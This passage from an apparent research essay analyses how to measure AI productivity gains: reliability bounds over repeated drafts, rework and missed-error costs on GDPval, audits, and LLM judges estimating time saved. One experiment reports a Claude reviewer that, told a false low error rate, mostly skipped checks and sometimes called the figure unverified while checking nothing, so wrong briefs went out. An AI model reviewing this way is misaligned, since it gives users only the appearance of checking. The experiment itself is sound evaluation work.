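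Lijo simulated a population of tasks with an average success rate of 80%, in which 22.5% of tasks were truly reliable. With ten drafts per task, the identified set for the reliable share runs from 8% to 41%. It would run from 0% to 59% with two drafts and from 0% to 89% with one.

An analyst can estimate the share as a single number by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. When Lijo assumed the correct family of shapes, the estimate was 22.9%, close to the truth. When there were really two kinds of tasks, the same method gave 40%, although the true share was 50%.

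Researchers will also overstate the success rate on reliable tasks if they use the same drafts to choose those tasks and to score them. Suppose every task has a success rate of exactly 80%, so none is reliable. By luck, at least nine of ten drafts will pass on 37.6% of tasks. An analyst who labels those tasks reliable and averages their scores will report a success rate of 93%, but new drafts on the same tasks would pass 80% of the time. Choosing tasks with half of the drafts and scoring them with the other half removes this bias, though it leaves fewer drafts for each step.

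Saved benchmark results can mislead in the same way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks that AI agents were recorded as passing, and every model's average score fell on the tasks where the result varied. One agent, run five times on a set of 87 tasks, passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time.

A simple way to avoid the range is to report how often all k drafts pass. That is the average of pᵏ, so k drafts identify it. In Lijo's simulated population, all ten drafts would pass 21% of the time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday office work, with three runs per task. The best agent solved 84.0% of tasks in at least one run, 68.2% on a single run and 50.0% in all three.

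Models can rank differently on single-run success than on success in every run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 tasks 20 times each, and GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single run but second on passing all 20. The all-20 figures are somewhat too high because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that passed 19 of its 20 runs counts as 0.36 of a success instead of zero.

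Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) show in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that such plug-in figures are too high on average. They recommend counting directly when there are enough runs and otherwise fitting a family of Beta distributions. When they used five runs to predict performance over 60, the fitted distributions reduced the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4 on graduate-level science questions, and from about 14 to between 5 and 7 on two sets of mathematics problems. These gains depend on the fitted distribution being close to the real one.

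### What would narrow these ranges?

For a model working alone, more drafts narrow the range, which mostly requires computing and inspection. Repeating people's work is harder because a second attempt benefits from the first, so someone else would have to do each task under the other condition. At METR's original pay of $150 an hour and an average of two hours per task, a second pass through the 246 tasks would cost about $74,000, and METR would need to find more people who know those projects well. The difference between two people's times also reflects their skill, not just the effect of AI. Having several people do each task in each condition would average out differences in skill and identify the share of tasks on which AI helps on average across people.

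Using predictive covariates is an easier way to narrow the range. As with Lee's trimming bounds, calculating the range separately for groups of similar tasks and then averaging never widens it, given unlimited data. Suppose developers in the four-task example can tell in advance that A and B are short and C and D are long. Suppose also that with AI the short tasks take 10 and 30 minutes and the long ones take 50 and 70. AI must then help on at least half of the tasks in each group, so the range narrows from 25%–100% to 50%–100%.

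Developers' forecasts are an obvious covariate. The forecasts were predictive of task times in METR's first trial, and the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that they also gave some indication of where AI would help in the second. But the analyst has to avoid splitting the data too finely. If each group contained one task done with AI and one without, the plug-in formula would return a single number instead of a range, regardless of the true share.

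The option that costs the least money is to assume that AI preserves ranks, so the tenth-fastest task without AI is also the tenth fastest with it. This fixes the pairing and gives an exact share, which is 100% in the four-task example. The pawnshop study reports results under this assumption alongside its bounds. The assumption is hard to believe for AI, because a tool that cuts one 20-hour task to 2 hours and barely helps with another changes their order. A weaker assumption is that tasks that take longer without AI also tend to take longer with it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) lists this kind of assumption, called stochastic monotonicity, among the ways researchers have tightened Makarov bounds. The weaker assumption is easier to defend but usually still leaves a range of possible shares.

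Researchers can also choose a question that needs no pairing. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that randomly showed judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Nobody learns how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, so they could not identify the judges' error rate with or without the recommendation. They could still identify the difference between the two rates, and found no significant improvement.

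That result does not show how often the recommendation changed a decision. The judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. The bounds for yes-or-no results imply that seeing it brought the judges into agreement with the algorithm in 5.6% to 30.1% of hearings.

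## How do rework and missed errors change the time saved?

A trial that stops the clock at handover can make careless work look more efficient. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second only skims it and finishes in 6. The trial would record the second analyst as saving 28 minutes more, even though someone still has to deal with the two wrong figures in that brief.

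### What the clock records

Work done with AI has up to five costs: writing the prompt, waiting for the draft, checking it, repairing the errors that the check finds, and dealing later with the errors it missed. An escaped defect is an error still present when the worker hands the work over for use. If prompting, waiting and checking take P, L and V minutes, the average total cost in Lijo's model is

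P + L + V + q × s × R + q × (1 − s) × c.

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, s is the chance that the check finds the error, R is the time needed to repair an error the worker finds, and c is the time lost later to an error the worker misses.

Suppose prompting and waiting take 5 minutes each and checking takes 10. One draft in five contains an error, and the worker catches 80% of these errors when checking. Repairing a caught error takes 15 minutes, while a missed one takes up 120 minutes of someone's time later. The worker spends 22.4 minutes per task on average, and missed errors add 4.8, for a total of 27.2. A worker who skips the check spends only 10 minutes, but missed errors add 24, for a total of 34.

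A trial that times people until they hand over their work captures all the time a task takes except the time later spent fixing errors they missed. METR's first developer trial also counted the time developers spent on corrections after code review, but not on later repairs.

### Counting rework twice

Trials can miss rework, but adding it to recorded times that already include it counts it twice. A benchmark that Lijo proposed in April 2026 made this mistake by adding the time of a full redo for every faulty draft.

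In the invented 60-minute task, suppose a quarter of the 30-minute first passes need a full 60-minute redo. If timing continues until the redo is finished, the average is 45 minutes, a saving of 25%. Adding the redo time again raises the average to 60 minutes and reduces the saving to zero. The corrected score is always too low by exactly the share of faulty drafts. Lijo confirmed this by simulation before withdrawing the old benchmark.

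Rework therefore needs to be subtracted from the measured saving only if it happened after timing stopped. If nobody knows how much of the rework is already included in the recorded 45 minutes, the saving could be anywhere from 0 to 15 minutes.

### GPT-5 on GDPval, 2025

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI models from OpenAI and other companies with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's announcement said that frontier models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, which counts only the time a model takes to generate a draft. The paper also estimates the time an expert would take with the model's help. It uses four averages from 220 tasks:

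- An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task unaided. Experts reported these times themselves, and other professionals checked them.
- Reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes. Software recorded how long graders took the first time they judged a given task.
- GPT-5 generates a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the expert.
- Graders rated GPT-5's draft better than the expert's own work 39% of the time.

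In the simplest workflow, the expert requests one draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the speedup is 404/360 = 1.12x. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the same calculation gives 0.87x, so the expert would have been faster without it.

The assumption that every failed draft needs a full redo largely determines this result. Lijo replaces it with a range, from no repair time at all to a full redo. If repairs take no time, the expert spends only 113.5 minutes, and the speedup is 3.56x. With f for the average repair time as a share of a full redo,

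speedup = 404 / (113.5 + 246.4 × f).

GPT-5's speedup in this workflow therefore lies between 1.12x and 3.56x. The claim that GPT-5 makes experts at least twice as fast fails once f exceeds 36%. If the share of failed drafts also varies, this threshold becomes a breakdown frontier, the set of combinations for which the failed share multiplied by f equals about 22%.

Some evidence suggests that many failures were mild. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the drafts that lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", roughly 48% were "acceptable but subpar", and 23% favoured the model's draft. If the bad and catastrophic drafts needed a full redo and the others needed no work, the speedup would be about 2.2x. It would drop below 2x if bringing a subpar draft up to standard took more than about 14% as long as a full redo.

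The lower limit of 1.12x may be too high because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average task time. GPT-5 failed more often on long tasks, so this product understates the time needed to redo failures. If the failed tasks take 18% longer than average to do by hand, the saving disappears. The workflow also omits the time spent writing prompts, even though GDPval's prompts are unusually complete and GPT-5 did worse with shorter ones. Spending 44 minutes writing a prompt would also cancel the saving at the lower limit.

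The inputs are uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, without explaining the difference from 404 minutes. Using the longer time changes the range to 1.24x to 5.0x. Graders ranked two or more pieces of work together, so reviewing a single draft might take less than 109 minutes, though someone responsible for the result might check more carefully.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, which gives a speedup of 1.39x. The calculation gives every draft of every task the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the others, new drafts wouldn't help, and the best possible speedup would be 1.12x. The speedup could also be higher than 1.39x, because experts may write better prompts after seeing a failure and review later drafts faster.

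### What better models change

Newer models fail much less often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with experts, against 38.8% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure suggests that the 39% above includes ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Drafts can also take longer to generate. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as experts, so a draft could take up to 37 minutes. The table still uses GDPval's figures of 404 minutes for an expert to do the task and 109 minutes to review a draft. For GPT-5.5, it includes one case with a 37-minute wait and one with no wait, which applies if the expert does other work in the meantime.

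| Model | Wins or ties | Minutes of waiting | Speedup if failed drafts need a full redo | Speedup if repairs take no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4.5 | 1.12x | 3.56x |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 37 | 1.53x | 2.77x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 37 | 1.95x | 2.77x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 0 | 2.38x | 3.71x |

As fewer drafts need repair, the lower limit on the speedup rises and the range narrows. With GPT-5, a 2x speedup required repairs to take less than 36% of the time of a redo, but with GPT-5.5 and a 37-minute wait, they can take up to 92%. The upper limit hardly depends on the model, because an expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft cannot be more than 3.7 times as fast, even if the drafts are perfect and instant. These figures count a tie as a usable draft. If only clear wins count, GPT-5.2's rate of usable drafts falls to 49.8% and its lower limit to 1.16x.

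For models released since then, published comparisons with human experts are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only a rating on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, three AI judges compare models' work in pairs, on a scale where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1600. Opus 5.5's rating implies that it would win about 82% of comparisons with that model, but the ratings don't measure how many of a model's drafts an expert would accept.

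Converting the ratings into win rates against experts is risky. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source, puts expert work at about 1,000 on the June 2026 scale. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would then imply that it beats experts about 94% of the time, but OpenAI's figure is 84.9% with ties included. A newer model also isn't necessarily better at these tasks, since Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. If a late-2026 model does at least as well as GPT-5.5 and the expert doesn't wait, the speedup in this workflow is between 2.4x and 3.7x.

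### The price of a missed error

All these GDPval figures assume that review catches every error. If it doesn't, some of the saving comes at the cost of escaped defects, and someone has to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. Lijo calculates the price at which the answer changes, called the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task.

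If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using if each defect takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. This break-even time has the same form as the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio that health economists use to compare treatments. If we know only that there are between one and six extra defects per hundred tasks, the break-even time is between 300 and 1,800 minutes.

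Published studies rarely provide the numbers for this calculation. Among the studies that Lijo reviewed, only one both showed people working faster but making more errors with AI and reported quality as an error rate. It was a trial of management consultants, for which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Group | Correct answers | Average minutes | Break-even cost of a wrong answer (minutes) |
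|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 49 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | 47 |

GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct, which is longer than the whole task took by hand. A wrong recommendation to a client could easily take longer to correct. The estimates also have sampling error, which makes the break-even time very imprecise when the difference in error rates is close to zero.

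Some tasks don't need this calculation. In a trial of professional writing by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, people with AI took 40% less time and received grades 18% higher. AI was therefore better by these measures, however heavily one weighs errors against time.

### Trust and checking

How many errors escape depends on how carefully people check, and therefore on how far they trust the model. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a worker who knows the error rate q should check for

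κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R),

and should not check at all if q is below q†.

If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes, then q† is 0.85%. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check lasts about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2%, the best check lasts about 4 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Over this range, a better model saves time without reducing the number of missed errors. The exact result depends on the detection curve, and with other curves the share of drafts that go out with an error changes somewhat.

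Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%. The worker checks for less than a minute and appears to save about 12 minutes per task. But the escape rate rises to 8.5%, and the total time, including later repairs, rises by about 33 minutes.

Lijo tested how such misplaced trust affects AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-drafted briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up any figure in the original company statements. In its prompt, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Of the 40 drafts, 30% contained one planted error.

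When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the prompt gave a false rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Skipping the check was sensible at 3%, since a full check took 27 minutes and the expected loss from skipping it was only 18 minutes. At the true rate, the expected loss was 180 minutes. The false rate saved about 21 minutes per draft, but the missed errors added an average of 135. It would have saved time overall only if each missed error added less than about 95 minutes, far below the 600 given in the prompt.

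Claude, as the reviewer, corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the additional missed errors came from fewer lookups. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, Claude called the figure unverified but checked nothing, and 7 briefs went out with the error.

The experiment used one model, with planted errors and costs stated in the prompt, so it doesn't show how people would respond. But the same mechanism could affect an uplift trial. Participants who trust the AI too much will finish sooner, and this will count as a larger time saving unless someone audits their work.

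### What is known about rework rates

METR's first developer trial provides some of the most direct evidence on rework, because it timed corrections after code review and assigned AI at random. On the 230 tasks with a recorded correction time, Lijo finds that corrections took an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 12.1 minutes, so the difference could be zero. METR's slowdown estimate already includes these minutes, so adding them again would count them twice. The correction times cover only problems that a reviewer noticed before accepting the code.

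Software delivery data cover far more work but can count rework as output. The Microsoft study of command-line coding agents found that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted. That total includes pull requests that repair earlier ones. If 19% of the adopters' pull requests were repairs made necessary by AI-assisted work, the adopters would have produced no more new work than predicted. To rule this out, researchers would have to link each repair to the change that caused it.

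Surveys leave out rework that the respondent never sees. OpenAI says that the average user of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for companies, reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Users can subtract the time they spend fixing drafts themselves, but not the time lost to errors that nobody has found or that a colleague fixes later. A missed error that takes a colleague two hours to fix would cancel the reported saving if it happened every two to three working days. Even a user's own time is hard to judge, as METR's first trial showed.

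None of these measures identifies r, the share of AI-assisted work that later needs redoing. METR's minutes come closest, but applying them to other work means assuming a rework rate.

### When rework delays other tasks

Rework can also hold up tasks that contain no errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that handles tasks one at a time as they arrive at random. By hand, a task takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, every task takes half an hour to review, and 15% need rework averaging 2.3 hours, so the average is 51 minutes. If a tasks arrive per hour and each takes T hours, the average wait before work on a task begins is

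a × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − a × E[T])) hours,

where E[T] is the average of T and E[T²] is the average of its square. Squaring gives long tasks extra weight, so occasional long repairs can lengthen the queue even when the average task gets shorter. With one arrival every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 arrivals per hour, waits are shorter with AI, because the team working by hand is close to its capacity.

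This example makes the problem look larger than it is, because the wait excludes the time spent on the task itself. With that time included, a task takes 93 minutes from arrival to completion, both by hand and with AI. The total is never more than about a minute longer with AI, whatever the arrival rate. The effect is much stronger if the same amount of rework falls on fewer tasks. If 3% of tasks needed about 12 hours of rework each, the average wait with one arrival every two hours would be about two hours.

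In the model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus average rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. With half an hour of review and 2.3 hours per repair, this condition fails once more than 21% of tasks need rework. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a busy team has reason to check fewer drafts, because checking delays the tasks waiting behind it, and more errors may then go unnoticed. These results are theoretical, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. Researchers could test the results in a real team by recording both the average task time and how much task times vary.

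### Auditing a random sample

Auditing a random sample of finished work can replace an assumed rate of escaped defects with a measured one, as it could for rework in the 60-minute task. To measure the excess, the audit has to cover work done with and without AI. The auditor shouldn't know which is which, a condition also included in Lijo's reporting checklist.

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task, and the auditor examines 200 pieces of work done with AI and 200 done without it. The auditor finds errors in 5% of the AI-assisted work and 2% of the rest. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.6. At the top of that interval, AI stops saving time once each extra error takes up about 270 minutes. The interval also includes zero, so AI may add no errors. With 2,000 audits in each condition and the same error rates, the interval is 1.9 to 4.1 points, and the break-even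 time per extra error is between about 435 and 965 minutes.

Auditors also miss errors. If they find 80% of the errors in both conditions, a measured excess of 3 points corresponds to a true excess of 3.75 points, and the break-even cost falls from 600 minutes to 480. Planting known errors in the sample can help estimate the auditors' detection rate, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

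An audit can also test whether a model is reliable enough for its drafts to go unchecked. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all free of errors is (1 − q)ᵏ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

k ≥ ln(20) / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

Showing that a model makes errors on fewer than 1% of drafts requires auditing 299 drafts and finding no errors. For the 0.85% threshold in the checking example, the number is 352. If one audited draft contains an error, the number needed rises to about 4.7/q, where q is the threshold error rate.

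In one case in Lijo's experiment, checking turned out to be unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs count as independent. At the prices in the prompt, a full check is worth its price only if the error rate is above 4.5%, and it takes about 67 audits with no errors to rule out a rate that high. In a comparison on 20 briefs, having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through.

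A model needs a true error rate well below the threshold q to pass such a test reliably. At half of q, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3/q audits without an error. For a 90% chance, its error rate has to be below about q/28. The result applies only to the kind of task and model version that the auditor sampled. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, 299 audits would take about 540 hours, though a company that already reviews every draft only needs to count the errors it finds.

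## How can time saved be estimated when nobody did the work without AI?

Nobody can measure how long a task already done with AI would have taken without it. When everyone uses AI and few people will give it up for a trial, researchers record the AI-assisted work and get a guess of the time without AI, either from the worker or from a language model, called a judge, that reads the record. The time savings factor is this guessed time divided by the time spent with AI.

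If the guess is k times the true unaided time, as in the 40-minute example, the true speedup is the time savings factor divided by k.

### METR's transcript judge

In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff had generated in January. It estimated the two times as follows:

1. For time with AI, METR counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents.
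2. For time without AI, GPT-4o summarised each transcript, keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. METR told it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up agents.

The seven people's time savings factors ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x. Resampling each person's days to allow for chance variation widened the range to about 1.5x to 13x. The wider range doesn't account for any error in the judge's guesses.

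METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated unaided times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated 8 more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The judge was usually within a factor of 2 to 3 of these estimates, with occasional larger misses. On a log scale, its estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.83. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, because a judge that always gave twice the true time would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

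The human estimates are guesses too. Shape of Code's blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) puts 66% of human estimates for software tasks within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four. Random errors of this size don't cancel out when the estimates are added up. If each estimate is equally likely to be double or half the actual time, the total will be 25% too high on average.

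The measured time with AI can also be wrong. In the most extreme session, with a factor of 196, someone sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes unaided, so METR's method must have counted only about four minutes of the person's time. Any time spent reading the evaluation counted only if the person also typed a message in the same window.

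### From four assisted hours to a whole day

A person who does AI-assisted tasks 4x faster has an overall speedup of less than 4x if they also spend time on work that AI doesn't speed up. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours coding with Claude Code at 4x and 4 hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings 4, for a total of 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 20/8 = 2.5x.

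If the judge overstates unaided time by a factor of 2, the coding would really have taken 8 hours, and the day's speedup falls to 12/8 = 1.5x. In general, if h is the share of working hours spent on the recorded tasks, F is the time savings factor on those tasks and g is the speedup on everything else,

speedup for the day = h × F/k + (1 − h) × g.

With g = 1, the breakdown point for "AI saves time" is k = F, or 4 in this example.

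The speedup for the whole day is less sensitive to unrecorded time than the factor on coding is. Suppose the researcher spent one of the other 4 hours reading the AI's code. The factor on coding falls from 4x to 3.2x, but the day's speedup only falls from 2.5x to about 2.4x, because the day still has 8 hours.

The table applies the same correction to METR's staff, assuming an eight-hour day and no time savings outside Claude Code. Staff member A averaged more than 11 hours a day in Claude Code, so the table uses A's factor for the whole day.

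| Staff member | Hours a day in Claude Code | Time savings factor | Day's speedup if the judge is accurate | If it overstates by 2 | If it overstates by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 11.6x | 11.6x | 5.8x | 3.9x |
| B | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| C | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| D | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| E | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x | 1.2x | 1.0x |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x | 1.2x | 1.0x |
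| G | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x | 1.0x | 0.95x |

If the judge were off by 2 to 3, about as much as it usually disagrees with people, A and B would still have clear savings, but G's could disappear. A also ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while everyone else averaged 1.5 or fewer. METR's first developer trial had people work on one task at a time, so it may have missed gains from running several agents at once.

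### Why METR calls the result a soft upper bound

METR thinks these factors probably overstate how much AI raised the staff's productivity. Some of its reasons rest on measurements and others are arguments.

| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| The judge guesses too high | Measured against other guesses: the judge exceeded the human estimate in most of the 34 cases, and staff members' own estimates of their daily speedup were all below the judge's |
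| People do some tasks only because AI makes them cheap | Measured for one person, on eight code changes |
| Most staff use Claude Code for only part of the day | Hours measured from transcripts; the lack of savings elsewhere is assumed |
| Specialists would be faster by hand than the generic engineer the judge imagines | Argument |
| The judge tends to count a task as successful when the user quits without complaining | An observed tendency, without a count |
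| The judge reads sessions separately, so it can credit work that was later undone or retried | Argument from the method, without a measured size |

The evidence that the judge guesses too high is fairly good, but nobody timed the same work without AI, so the size of the error is unknown. Staff may also have lowered their own estimates because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overrated AI.

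The factor F is an upper bound on the whole day's speedup if the judge doesn't guess too low (k is at least 1), METR hasn't overcounted the time with AI, and the person's other work speeds up by no more than F. METR points out how the last condition could fail. Suppose the researcher in the example spends 2 of the other 4 hours using a chatbot for non-coding work. The day's speedup exceeds 4x if the chatbot makes that work more than seven times as fast, or more than eleven times as fast if the judge has overstated the coding time by a factor of 2. METR considers this unlikely for its own staff, based on anecdotal evidence.

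The judge could also guess too low. A specialist would be faster than the generic engineer on familiar work, but someone who uses AI to work in an unfamiliar programming language might, without it, take much longer than that engineer. This could matter more for beginners than for METR's staff.

### Claude's estimates of its own savings

In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic applied a similar method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations covering many occupations. Claude read each conversation and estimated both how long a professional would need for the task without AI and how long the user had taken with it. METR had instead derived the time with AI from message records. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and using Claude reduced that time by about 80%. The estimated saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about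 95% for compiling information from reports.

Tamkin and McCrory found that rewording the prompt hardly changed Claude's ranking of tasks, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale. They also compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks, giving it only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and guessed too high more often than too low. The test was hard because Claude had far less information than a transcript provides, but it provides no evidence about legal or management work.

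The largest known omission is the time people spend on a task outside the chat, such as checking Claude's answer or continuing the work in another session. With the average figures, a task falls from 90 minutes to 18, a saving of 80%. If the user spends another 27 minutes on it outside the chat, the saving drops to 50%. If the task would have taken only 45 minutes by hand, those 27 minutes eliminate the saving. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a slowdown, though those trials tested earlier models.

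*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same judge on a million conversations. The average task would take 3.1 hours without AI and took 15.4 minutes with it, a ratio of about 12x. Claude judged that 67% of the conversations succeeded. If every failure meant doing the task by hand afterwards, the average time would be 15.4 + 0.33 × 186, or about 77 minutes, and the speedup would be 2.4x. That is probably too pessimistic, since a failed conversation can still contain useful work. But success was less common on longer tasks, which would take more time to redo. Appel and colleagues say their measures are directionally accurate but shouldn't be treated as exact.

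### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI looked for days when 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex produced more than they could have without AI. It had three language models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to write each merged pull request without AI, and used the median. By this measure, on 8.2% of the days when these people contributed code in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

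The three judges agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of at least 0.95, but not on how long the work would take. On the median pull request, the highest guess was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch reports that 25.1% of days had at least 12 estimated hours of work. If the guesses are half the true times, those days had at least 24 hours of work. If the guesses are twice the true times, fewer than 8.2% of days had that much.

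The upward trend is more reliable than the level, because a constant error in the judges' guesses could not create it. The share of days with at least 12 estimated hours also rose, from about 7% in late 2025 to 25%. But the upward trend starts from 2.0% in 2025, which is only two days out of 101. The judges' error may also have grown. If coding agents write longer code than people do for the same feature, a judge that estimates the time to write exactly that code will overstate the unaided time, and the overstatement will grow as agents do more of the writing.

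Even an accurate guess of 24 hours doesn't prove that AI helped. Epoch divides each pull request's hours evenly among the days when its author saved changes to the project's record. Someone who worked for three days but saved everything on the third day would appear to have done three days' work in one. Epoch has no independent record of working hours to check for this.

Estimates based on each user's largest request need even more care. According to OpenAI, 80.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% had delegated at least one task of more than eight hours. It also says that a model estimated these times for a 0.1% sample of users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. If someone makes 50 short requests and the model has a 1% chance of mistaking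 each for an eight-hour task, that person has about a 40% chance of being counted as having delegated one.

### Asking the workers

Workers know more than a judge about their own skills and what they did outside the chat. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The participants may be more enthusiastic about AI than most technical workers, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and half of the participants regularly used Claude Code.

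In METR's survey, seven people said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR also designed two of the survey questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

A larger survey doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions, and 86% reported working faster. The sessions show how the respondents use Claude but not how long the same work would take them without it. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions, who may have found Claude less useful.

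Survey estimates of time saved depend heavily on who answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports that OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at 100 companies found savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day. In an eight-hour day, that is a speedup of about 1.1x, compared with 3x among METR's respondents.

METR's first developer trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. The developers estimated a speedup of 1.25x, but the measured result was 0.84x, a slowdown, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the 2026 respondents overstated theirs by the same factor, their 3x would be about 2x. But that factor comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and people supervising several agents may misjudge their time by more or by less.

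### Calibrating the judge

Researchers could measure k instead of guessing it by timing a small sample of work done without AI. Suppose people do 50 randomly chosen tasks without AI and record how long each takes, and the judge then guesses the time for each. If the judge is typically off by a factor of 2 on individual tasks, comparing the guesses with the recorded times gives an estimate of k to within about 20%. This takes far fewer tasks than a trial of uplift because each task provides both the guess and the true time.

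A judge that relies on transcripts can't assess work done without AI, because that work leaves no transcript. Researchers could give the judge only the finished code, as Epoch does. They could also randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the judge's average guess for the AI-assisted tasks with the average recorded time for the others. Randomisation makes the two groups' true unaided times equal on average, so the ratio estimates k for real transcripts. This is less precise because it compares different tasks. If the guesses and the recorded times each have a standard deviation of 1 on a log scale, 50 tasks in each group estimate k only to within a factor of about 1.5.

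Suppose the first method gives a k of 1.6, with a range from 1.3 to 1.9. The correction then lowers the speedup for the researcher's day from 2.5x to between 1.6x and 2.0x.

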